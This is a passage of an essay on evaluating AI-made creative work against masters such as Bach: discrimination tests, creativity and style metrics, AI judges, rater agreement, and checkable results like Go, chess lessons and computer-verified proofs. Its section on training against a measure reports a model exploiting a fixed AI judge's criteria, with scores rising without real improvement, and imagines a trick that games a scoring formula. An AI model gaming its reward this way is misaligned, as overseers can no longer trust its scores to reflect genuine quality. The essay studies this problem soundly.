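Goodman's argument implies that a discrimination test measures what particular judges can notice at a particular time. Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's pieces and 5% of the master's, and judges see equal numbers of each. Judges who don't know this, and have no other clue, will be right 50% of the time. Once somebody points it out, they can answer "machine" whenever they see the phrase and "master" otherwise. They'll then correctly identify 60% of the model's pieces and 95% of the master's, or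 77.5% overall. The claim that these judges can't tell the model's work from the master's is now false, even though the model hasn't changed.

The model's makers can also learn about the phrase. If a new version uses it in only 5% of its pieces, the same judges fall back to 50%. Fine-tuning defeated the AI detector Pangram in a similar way. A published result should therefore state which version of the model the judges evaluated and how much of its work they had already studied.

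Van Meegeren couldn't repaint the *Emmaus* after critics noticed the eyes, so their chances of detecting the forgery improved with time. The same is true of any single machine-made piece, but each new model's work may have different flaws that judges have to learn to spot. Researchers could measure how fast judges learn by testing them, giving them a month with correctly labelled examples, and testing them again on new pieces from the same model. A second group could practise without labels, to show whether the labels made the difference. If the group given labels still did no better than guessing, that would be much stronger evidence of resemblance than a single test of untrained judges.

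Judges can also get worse if unlabelled imitations enter the precedent class. Irvin argues that an undetected forgery can distort people's understanding of many other works, because they attribute the forger's habits to the master and then look for those habits elsewhere. If machine-made chorales circulated as Bach's, students would learn from them, and later models might be trained on them. A later test could then find close agreement between the machine's work and Bach's because some of the chorales attributed to Bach were machine-made.

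### The forgeries nobody has found

Famous forgeries are a biased sample, so they are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Suppose forgers submit 100 fakes. Experts reject 90 and accept 10, and two of those 10 are later exposed. The public hears only about those two, so experts seem unreliable even though they caught 90% of the fakes. But the other eight remain in collections, so the experts have made five times as many mistakes as the public knows about.

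Nobody can count the undetected fakes, and the known ones are probably not typical, because the most convincing imitations are the least likely to be caught. Van Meegeren confessed because he faced a charge of collaboration. If he hadn't sold a picture to Göring, the *Emmaus* might have hung as a Vermeer for much longer. Michel had published samples of his handwriting, and a more careful forger with a less famous target might have escaped notice. The known cases may also exaggerate the advantage of physical evidence over stylistic judgment, because fakes that experts immediately reject for their style rarely make the news.

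Stories about forgery also distract from the opposite mistake, rejecting genuine work. Dirk Hannema, who organised the 1935 exhibition, ruined his reputation by accepting false Vermeers. He was also widely scorned for insisting that a painting of a windmill was by Vincent van Gogh. Specialists accepted that attribution about 25 years after Hannema died.

Controlled experiments avoid the counting problem that these cases have. Researchers know how many works of each kind they used, so they can count both the imitations that experts accept and the genuine works that experts reject.

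## Measures of creativity and of closeness to a style

A discrimination test shows how often a set of works fools judges, but it doesn't score each work. Researchers who want to compare thousands of machine-made stories or chorales have developed measures that do, some for creativity and others for closeness to a master's style. Nobody has shown that any existing measure gives its highest scores to works that improve on the exemplars, which it would have to do to support a claim of superiority.

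### Novelty, surprise and value

Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are "new, surprising and valuable". Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) quote this definition in *CLIN*, a study of short Persian literary texts, and *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same three criteria to language models. Requiring value excludes what Kant called original nonsense, but Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, define creativity without considering how much anyone values the work. Under such a definition, proof that a chorale is creative would not be evidence that it is better than Bach's.

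Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to the whole culture. If a model trained only on music from before 1750 used a chord progression that Chopin later made famous, the progression would be new to the model but not to the culture.

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) proposes 18 criteria for judging a program by its output. People rate each output for *typicality* (how clearly it belongs to the genre) and *quality* (how good an example it is). An output counts as novel if it is untypical of the genre or absent from the *inspiring set*, the works that guided the program's construction (for a trained model, its exemplars). This avoids asking people to rate novelty directly.

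Imagine a model that learns from 350 Bach chorales and then writes 100 pieces. Ten are exact copies of chorales it learned from. Of the 90 new pieces, 45 are good and typical, 3 are good and untypical, and 42 are poor. Five of the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Share of the inspiring set that the program reproduced | 10/350, or 3% |
| 10a | Share of the output that is not a copy | 90/100, or 90% |
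| 14 | Share of the output that is new and good | 48/100, or 48% |
| 17 | Share of the new pieces that are good and typical | 45/90, or 50% |
| 18 | Share of the new pieces that are good and untypical | 3/90, or 3% |

A skilled imitator would score well on criterion 17, while a real advance on Bach would show up in criterion 18. But criterion 18 can't be calculated until someone has separated those three pieces from the untypical failures. Ritchie's framework includes value, unlike most later automatic measures, but judges must supply the ratings.

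### Panels of experts

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the best-known way of getting such ratings, the *consensual assessment technique*. Several experts in a field rate a set of works separately, without a list of criteria, and the researcher checks whether they agree. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Amabile and Pillemer, who write that a product is creative "to the extent that expert raters independently agree" that it is. They argue that creativity outside the laboratory also depends on subjective assessment.

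This is a sensible way to compare ordinary work. In a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 13 judges rated teenagers' essays, poems and stories, and the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. But if expert agreement defines creativity, a panel can't be wrong about an advance, and a work that every expert rejects is uncreative even if later composers learn from it for decades.

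Other panels work from a checklist. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted the Torrance test, which scores people's creative thinking on the number, variety, originality and detail of their ideas. Eight writers and teachers helped them draw up 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, such as whether it has a meaning below the surface. Ten other experts answered these questions for 48 stories of about 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three AI models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing its source.

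The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. These models are long out of date, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, ranging from 0.27 on whether a story was coherent to 0.66 on whether its theme was original. They agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

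That correlation may be poor evidence of how well the checklist separates good stories from very good ones. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and the machine stories about 3. If each expert's scores had otherwise varied at random, with a standard deviation of 3 tests, this gap alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.61. A better trial for present purposes would test whether experts still agreed on the ranking when all the stories were by professionals.

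A checklist also has a maximum score. Two stories that pass all 14 tests get the same score, even if one is a masterpiece, and a new kind of merit adds nothing to the score unless a question covers it. Zou and Xu, also quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, make this objection to fixed scoring guides in general.

### Counting borrowed phrases

Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for properties that a computer can count. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the *Creativity Index*, which measures how much of a text also appears on the web. For a given length L, the computer finds every sequence of L or more words that the text shares with a huge reference collection, then works out what share of the text's words lie outside all of them. The index adds up these shares for lengths from 5 to 12:

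U(L) = words outside every shared sequence of L or more words / all words in the text

Creativity Index = U(5) + U(6) + ... + U(12)

Suppose the collection contains the first seven words of the 12-word sentence "At the end of the day the organist folded his shadow away" in that order, but no sequence of five or more words from it that includes any of the last five. For lengths 5, 6 and 7, the first seven words count as borrowed, so U is 5/12, or about 0.42. For lengths 8 to 12, nothing matches and U is 1. The total is 3 × 5/12 + 5 = 6.25, out of a possible 8.

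The same words in a random order might read "Shadow the day folded organist at end his the away of the." The collection almost certainly contains none of this string's five-word sequences, so it scores the full 8. A 12-word sentence quoted exactly from a great novel scores 0.

The index detects copying, which helps in judging any model that claims to extend a master's work. But *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) points out that unusual word sequences indicate rare wording, not original ideas.

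In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well novelty of this kind predicts what writers consider creative. They used *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. The researchers calculated the probabilities from how often word sequences occurred in trillions of words of training text.

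Twenty-six professional writers then examined phrases from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI stories on similar subjects. A phrase counted as creative if a writer thought it was original, made sense and suited its context. Less predictable phrases were more likely to meet this standard, but writers judged only about 9% of the most novel group creative. This is partly because creative phrases are rare. Writers marked only 7% of all phrases as original. A high novelty score can therefore help identify phrases worth examining, but it is weak evidence that they are creative.

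The score doesn't measure what a phrase reveals or whether it fits the passage. One writer admired "Even when you're here, you're not here" for what it revealed about a couple, although its words are very common. The AI model GPT-5 wrote of someone saying morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a highly novel phrase that didn't fit the passage.

The same score could also mean different things depending on who wrote the text. In stories by two open-source models, more novel phrases were less likely to suit their context, but the human stories showed no such relationship. A threshold that works for human writing could therefore let through many machine-written phrases that don't fit.

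### Distance from a style

Measures of closeness to a style, by contrast, give the best scores to works that resemble the master's. The grading function that Fang and colleagues wrote for Bach chorales compares a piece with Bach's chorales as a group. It measures how often the piece uses each pitch, note length, chord type and melodic interval, how often it breaks the rule against parallel fifths and octaves, and how long its repeated passages are.

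For each feature, the function calculates how much of the piece's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match Bach's. Suppose 70% of a piece's notes last one beat and 30% last half a beat, while Bach's proportions are 60% and 40%. Matching Bach means moving 10% of the notes by half a beat, so the distance is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The grade is a weighted sum of these distances, and lower is better.

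Given one real chorale and one from a model, the function picked Bach's about 92% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human experts. But there were only five experts, and each heard three pairs. Their score matches 13 correct answers out of 15, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 98%, and one more correct answer would have put them ahead. The result is good evidence that simple statistics could distinguish this model's chorales from Bach's, but not that they do so better than experts. The model's chorales differed from Bach's far more in parallel fifths and octaves than in any other feature.

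Bach's own chorales have a median grade of 4.91, where 0 is perfect, because each differs somewhat from the average of them all. A piece graded 0 would match Bach's habits more exactly than his own chorales usually do, much as GPT-3 overused Daniel Dennett's favourite phrases. The chorales in which he did something unusual probably get some of his worst grades.

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts works by author. Edwards, Maezawa and Dixon (2026), in *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning*, trained a music model on recordings by 12 jazz pianists and added a component to set whose style it used. They gave the model a short opening to continue, then used a classifier to identify the pianist at successive points in the continuation. The classifier had correctly identified the pianist in 98.8% of real recordings that were not in its training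 data.

| Model | Perplexity | Classifier names the intended pianist |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the 12 pianists | 11.41 | 25% |
| After training, without style conditioning | 6.96 | 37% |
| After training, with style conditioning | 6.82 | 70% |

The model without conditioning did better than the 8% expected by chance, probably because the opening already contained clues to the pianist. Conditioning nearly doubled the classifier's success but barely changed perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next note of a real performance. Edwards and colleagues explain that when the model is given the real preceding notes, the next note is fairly predictable whoever is playing. Style becomes visible when the model has to continue from its own output.

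In a check for copying, the continuations resembled their closest training performance less than other real performances did. A new classifier trained only on the machine's music correctly identified the pianist in 95% of real recordings, which is good evidence that the model had captured differences between the pianists.

However, the classifier has to pick one of the 12. If it picks Hank Jones, it has rated the music as closer to Jones's style than to the other 11, but the music might still not sound much like Jones. The researchers chose these pianists because programs could easily tell them apart, but success rates still ranged from 96% for Jones and Dick Hyman to 29% for Cedar Walton. Hyman's score may be inflated, because the classifier also picks him in many of its mistakes.

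No listeners have judged the results yet. Hyman's own work could provide another useful comparison, since in 1994 he published 15 studies in the styles of great jazz pianists, including some of these 12. If the classifier attributed a performance of his Art Tatum study to Tatum, that would suggest it relies on the same features as a skilled human imitator. If the classifier attributed it to Hyman, it might be relying on habits that no listener associates with style.

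### Why neither kind of measure finds an advance

An invented example shows what goes wrong when researchers use these measures to look for work that surpasses the master. In it, 70% of the moves in Bach's melodies are steps, 20% small leaps and 10% large leaps. A melody's *closeness* is 100 minus the percentage of its moves that would have to change type to match those proportions. Its *novelty* is the percentage of its eight-note sequences that never occur in Bach.

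| Melody | Steps, small leaps, large leaps | Closeness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bach melody with one note changed | 68%, 22%, 10% | 98 | 18 |
| A true extension of Bach's style | 55%, 25%, 20% | 85 | 60 |
| Random notes | 20%, 30%, 50% | 50 | 100 |

The near copy scores highest on closeness to the style, and the random notes score highest on novelty. The true extension is the only one of the three pieces worth writing, but it ranks second on both measures.

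Combining the two measures can still rank a shuffled melody above the original. If closeness counts twice as much as novelty, the extension scores 77, ahead of the near copy at 71 and the random notes at 67. Shuffling the extension's moves into a random order keeps their proportions the same, so closeness is still 85, but novelty rises to perhaps 90 because the shuffling destroys most of the familiar phrases. The shuffled melody therefore scores 87. No choice of weights can fix this, because neither measure contains any information about whether the melody is good.

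### AI models as judges

An AI model can read a whole story and judge its quality, so it might supply the missing value, but early attempts failed. In the 2023 study of short stories, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three AI models apply the 14 tests, and the models' answers barely correlated with the experts'.

Newer models have done better, but not consistently. Modarres and colleagues compared seven AI judges with five people who rated 200 short Persian texts. On human-written texts, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for overall creativity, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. On machine-written texts, the correlation for overall creativity fell to 0.20. Giving the judges examples, combining their votes and having them debate did not consistently improve the results. Simple word statistics matched people's ratings of originality,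 richness of ideas and detail about as well as the best AI judge.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) is the broadest comparison of automatic measures with human ratings. It used 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities without knowing the sources. The researchers found that neither the seven automatic scores they tested nor an AI judge could reliably replace these ratings.

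The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Perplexity did no better, and people slightly preferred the more predictable stories. For the human stories, the rank correlation between the AI judge's ratings and people's ratings was 0.23 on creativity and 0.01 on surprise. It was highest on elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because detail is easier to recognise than originality.

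The judge also strongly favoured machine-made stories. People gave the two groups nearly equal ratings for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine stories. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and all 100 machine stories exactly 5. People may have missed merits in the machine stories, but the judge's identical scores can't show whether one of those stories surpassed the others. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, an open-source model, and other models may be less biased.

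AI judges can do much better when the task is narrower. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes a trial by Google and the startup OpenMic in which students did creative exercises, such as inventing interview questions for a character. Experts wrote detailed rules for scoring each item from 0 to 2, and a judge based on Google's Gemini applied the same rules. On 180 submissions, the judge's kappa with human experts was 0.66 for single items, and its total scores had a correlation of 0.88 with theirs.

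This strong agreement suggests that an AI model can apply experts' standards to the kind of work the experts had in mind. Students' exercises seldom contain merits that the people who wrote the scoring rules had never thought of. A work that surpassed Bach probably would, so we can't infer from the model's success on the exercises how it would judge such a work.

Measuring a narrower quality has also been partly successful. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) have a model propose ten next steps for a problem, group the proposals by meaning, and calculate how evenly the model's probability is spread over the groups. If all ten proposals express the same idea, the score is 0. If they fall into five equally probable groups, it is about 1.6. On practical puzzles that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, the measure's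 agreement with people's judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas had a kappa of 0.56. But it does not assess how good the ideas are, so a model with ten different bad ideas would get a high score.

### How much people agree

Most researchers test a measure by comparing it with human ratings, which is useful only if the ratings mean something. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues collected published figures on how far people agree about the qualities that such measures try to capture. They mainly studied which concepts one language model can convey to another in words. They found a study of human agreement for 679 of the criteria that models could already convey or seemed likely to convey as they improved. Agreement was high (0.80 or more) for 4% of these criteria, moderate for 43% and low (below 0.40) for 53%.

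These percentages are rough. The study with the 14 story tests alone accounts for 131 of the 357 low results, and without those the low share would be about 41%. Most of the matches are also loose, because researchers often measured agreement about a whole joke or manuscript, while the criterion concerned one aspect of it. Agreement was higher on a separate group of 65 criteria that models could not fully convey to one another, many of them about comedy and social identity. Of the 37 with a relevant study, 28 had moderate or high agreement.

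People seem to agree more about what a work contains than about how good or original it is. Trained coders reached an agreement score of 0.82 on whether a television scene included parody. When three comedians rated the originality of 240 jokes, their kappa was 0.19. Trained writers comparing short imitations of famous authors agreed much more than the comedians did, perhaps because choosing between two passages is easier than rating one alone.

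Published figures can also overstate agreement. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for writers' agreement on whether phrases were original. They used a version of kappa that assumes guessers would say yes half the time, because the usual version can be misleading when one answer is rare. But two writers who each marked a random 7% of phrases as original would agree on 87% of them, nearly always because both said no. That would give a kappa of 0.74 in this version, so the reported 0.78 is only a little better than random marking.

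Averages raise a different problem. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In one study that Spangher and colleagues cite, 66 people rated how sarcastic some synthetic speech sounded. The reliability was 0.15 for one person's rating and 0.92 for the average of all 66. A researcher who reported only the second figure could give the impression that the raters agreed with one another.

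Low reliability limits how well any measure can predict people's ratings, because even a perfect measure of quality can't predict their random part. Its expected correlation with the ratings is at most the square root of their reliability. The comedians' ratings of originality correlated with one another at 0.24 on average, so a perfect measure would correlate with one comedian's ratings at no more than about 0.49. The limit would rise to about 0.87 for the average ratings of ten such comedians.

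Researchers should therefore be careful about dismissing a measure because of a low correlation. But noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the main reason the Creativity Index correlates so weakly with creativity. Even if the ratings in the study by Tutone and colleagues were as unreliable as one comedian's, correcting for this would raise the correlation only from 0.07 to about 0.14.

More raters would reduce the noise, but they would also outvote a minority who perceived something the others missed. Suppose one musician on a panel of ten understands a new chorale and gives it 5 out of 5, while the other nine find it baffling and give it 2, for an average of 2.3. If all ten give a competent imitation of Bach a 3, a measure that perfectly predicted the panel's averages would be excellent by the usual method of validation, but it would rank the imitation above the new chorale.

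### What happens when a model trains against a measure

A measure that works reasonably well on existing texts can fail once a model's training rewards high scores on it. The training favours anything that raises the score, including features that have nothing to do with quality. In the invented example, the easiest way to beat the true extension would be to shuffle the moves of a real Bach melody. Closeness would be 100 and novelty perhaps 90, for a combined score of 97. A model trained for long enough might well discover this trick.

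In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in creative writing. They trained a small language model to write stories, using an AI judge that scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose almost to the maximum. But when a stronger AI model compared the stories with those the model had written before training, the trained model's win rate did not consistently improve as training continued.

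They had more success with a method that adds criteria during training. The judge compares two stories at a time instead of giving marks, and it starts with a single criterion. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another, which counts for half of the reward while the earlier ones share the rest. By the time the model has begun to exploit one criterion, it has to satisfy a new one. Its stories beat the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons on one AI-judged test, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with fixed criteria. Human evaluators preferred its stories 70.5% of the time.

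The human evaluation matters most, because the other comparisons relied on an AI model whose judgments might be biased. It shows that a model can learn to write stories that people like better without any new human examples or ratings. But people compared these stories with ones the same small model wrote before training, not with a professional author's.

The judge was also a fixed copy of the original model, so the training couldn't reliably reward any merit that the original model couldn't recognise in a story. An AI judge with the biases that Tutone and colleagues found could do more harm, by steering each new model towards the machine-made style the judge already favours.

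## Work that can be checked from outside: hidden originals, games and proofs

Human panels and AI judges can share blind spots. A weaker judge can still confirm stronger work if the work can be checked against something other than opinion, such as a hidden original, the result of a game, a program that checks proofs, or a later experiment. Each of these provides ground truth, but only for a narrow question.

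### Hidden letters

Many ancient Greek inscriptions have lost letters, which historians restore by looking for similar inscriptions. Nobody can check their guesses, because the original letters are gone. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by hiding letters that survive. They trained a neural network called Ithaca on most of a collection of 78,608 inscriptions. In the rest, they hid between one and ten consecutive letters and counted a restoration as correct only if every letter matched.

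Two graduate students with seven years of training in ancient history tried the same task. They could search the inscriptions used to train Ithaca for parallels, and they averaged 50 restorations in two hours. They also made restorations while viewing Ithaca's 20 best suggestions.

| Who restored the text | Completely correct | Error rate per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
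| Ithaca's first suggestion | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's suggestions | 71.7% | 18.3% |

Ithaca's list contained the right answer 78.3% of the time. Historians who always took its first suggestion would have scored about 62%, and those who recognised the right answer whenever it was listed would have scored at least 78%. The historians' actual score was about 60% of the way between those figures, so people who found the right text only a quarter of the time on their own could often correct a model that was much better at finding it. The comparison is approximate because the historians restored only a sample of the test inscriptions. Assael and colleagues also warn that it isn't a direct contest between people and machines, because historians normally use the stone and its setting as evidence.

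A successor called Aeneas does similar work for Latin. Google DeepMind (2025) trained it on more than 176,000 inscriptions, and it can use a picture of the stone as well as the text. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025) explains that Aeneas also retrieves related inscriptions, which historians can use to check its suggestions. Nature Asia reports that in a study with 23 historians, those working with Aeneas did better than either historians or Aeneas alone at restoring texts and identifying where they came from. Aeneas could also date inscriptions to within 13 years. According to Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*, the historians found its suggestions of context useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. The gain in confidence is much weaker evidence than the better restorations, because a persuasive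 wrong suggestion would also make people more confident.

When the damage is real, a restoration has to be checked against an editor's reconstruction, which is less reliable than a hidden original. Assael and colleagues had Ithaca restore an Athenian decree with 378 missing letters, and its version differed from a respected modern edition in 45 places. Some of those differences might be the editors' mistakes. In another trial, they left a group of decrees with disputed dates out of the training data, then asked Ithaca to date them. Its answers were on average 5 years from the dates that recent scholars propose, while the traditional dates were 27 years away. That supports the recent scholars, but nobody has an independent record of when the Athenians passed the decrees.

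### Hidden bars

Researchers could run the same test on Bach. They would remove four bars from a chorale and have a model fill the gap. A group of organists would also fill it, both with and without the model's suggestions. Nearly all of Bach's music is online, so the researchers would probably have to train their own model to make sure it hadn't seen the chorale. For a living novelist, they could use an unpublished manuscript.

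Counting exact matches would be too strict, because a composer usually has several good options, while Greek decrees use set formulas that leave few plausible ways to fill a short gap. A fairer measure would be the probability the model gave to the notes Bach wrote. If two models both predict the wrong chord, but one gave Bach's chord a probability of 30% and the other 1%, the first is evidently the better model of his habits.

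Bach harmonised some hymn tunes more than once, which gives a useful standard for judging a model. Suppose two of his settings of a tune typically have the same chord in 60% of places. A model that matches 60% of the chords in a hidden setting would then be as close to it as another setting by Bach typically is. That would be decent evidence that the model writes what Bach *could* have written, though its setting and the hidden one might still sound quite different.

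However researchers score such a test, the hidden original is the perfect answer, so a model can at best tie with the master. If it replaced a dull bar of Bach's with a better one, it would lose marks. The test can therefore support claims of resemblance and help us judge how far to trust a model's guesses about lost music, but it can't support a claim of superiority. That claim requires scoring that allows for an answer better than the master's, as the scoring of a game does.

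### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). One commentator first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. A program that only sharpened the preferences of the players it learned from, like the chess models that outplayed the humans they were trained on, would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

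AlphaGo's win is almost no evidence that the move was good, although people now cite the move as an example of machine creativity. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of the time if the move was good and 75% if it was slightly bad. One win then raises the odds that it was good by a factor of only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. Detecting a difference that small between two moves would take about 1,100 games played on from each. Programs can do this, but the result would apply to players as strong as those programs, since the same move could be a blunder for a person who doesn't see how to follow it up.

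### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find out whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, had knowledge that people lack, and whether people could learn it.

The researchers treated a *concept* as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each chess position. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it moves. They looked for directions along which the numbers were higher throughout the line it chose than in the inferior lines it rejected. This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar.

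The researchers tested whether each concept was useful by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checking whether that version then found the right moves in new positions. They kept only concepts that this version had not already learned, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

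Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
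| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster plays a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then brings it back to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. A much weaker player can follow this explanation and test it by moving the pawn back and letting a chess program play on.

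The grandmasters' scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published error suggests.

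It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared each concept with lessons on randomly chosen positions. Teaching a second group of grandmasters from random positions could have provided the same comparison, but there are very few world champions to recruit.

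The lessons test the machine as well as the pupils. Nobody can learn to predict random moves, so if people improve on new puzzles, the machine's moves must follow some pattern. A composer's pupils could show in the same way that a model's baffling chords are not what Kant called original nonsense. But people can learn bad habits too, so their improvement doesn't show that the moves or chords are good. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable only because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is, and a model that writes chorales has no such results.

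### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics has the widest gap between finding an answer and checking it. The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns maps made of polynomials. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others. Its *Jacobian determinant* describes how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, distinct points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, this holds for all distinct points, however far apart, so the map can always be reversed.

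In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that disproves this, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). If u stands for 1 + xy, the three numbers that the map returns are:

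first = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, which gives:

first = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

second = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The only other thing to check is that the determinant is the same everywhere, and any algebra program can confirm that it is always −2.

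Finding the map was much harder. Tao calculates that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,299 varying terms, all of which must cancel, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found one. Checking was quick, and computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published an independent one in a different system the next day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

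Mathematicians were certain the result was correct before they understood why. Tao relates the map to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Most cubics have three linear factors, so there are three ways to split one into a linear part and a quadratic part. That is why a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). But Tao has no completely satisfying geometric explanation of why the pairs of polynomials he needs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula, but not why they have those coefficients.

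### Proofs that only a computer checks

Most proofs are too long to verify by calculating a few fractions. Lean is a language in which people or AI models can write a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. Scientific American, reporting on an earlier OpenAI proof, writes that checking a proof this way "all but guarantees its correctness".

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the *local smoothing conjecture*, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, which lets someone who could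 never have found the proof check it by computer.

A reliable check makes rare successes usable. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 3,000 attempts it will probably produce about three correct proofs, and Lean would accept those and reject the rest. An expert panel that accepted 5% of the failures and 20% of the real advances, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would approve about 150 wrong proofs and probably reject most of the correct ones.

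It also makes selection harmless, because a proof is still correct if the model failed on other problems. For example, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If the person translating it into Lean left out the word "prime", Lean would accept a proof of the resulting trivial claim. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the results were released, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People have to make that comparison, but it is far less work than checking the proofs because they need to read only the statements and their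 definitions.

A paper may also contain more than Lean has checked. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, not the papers' argument that there are infinitely many.

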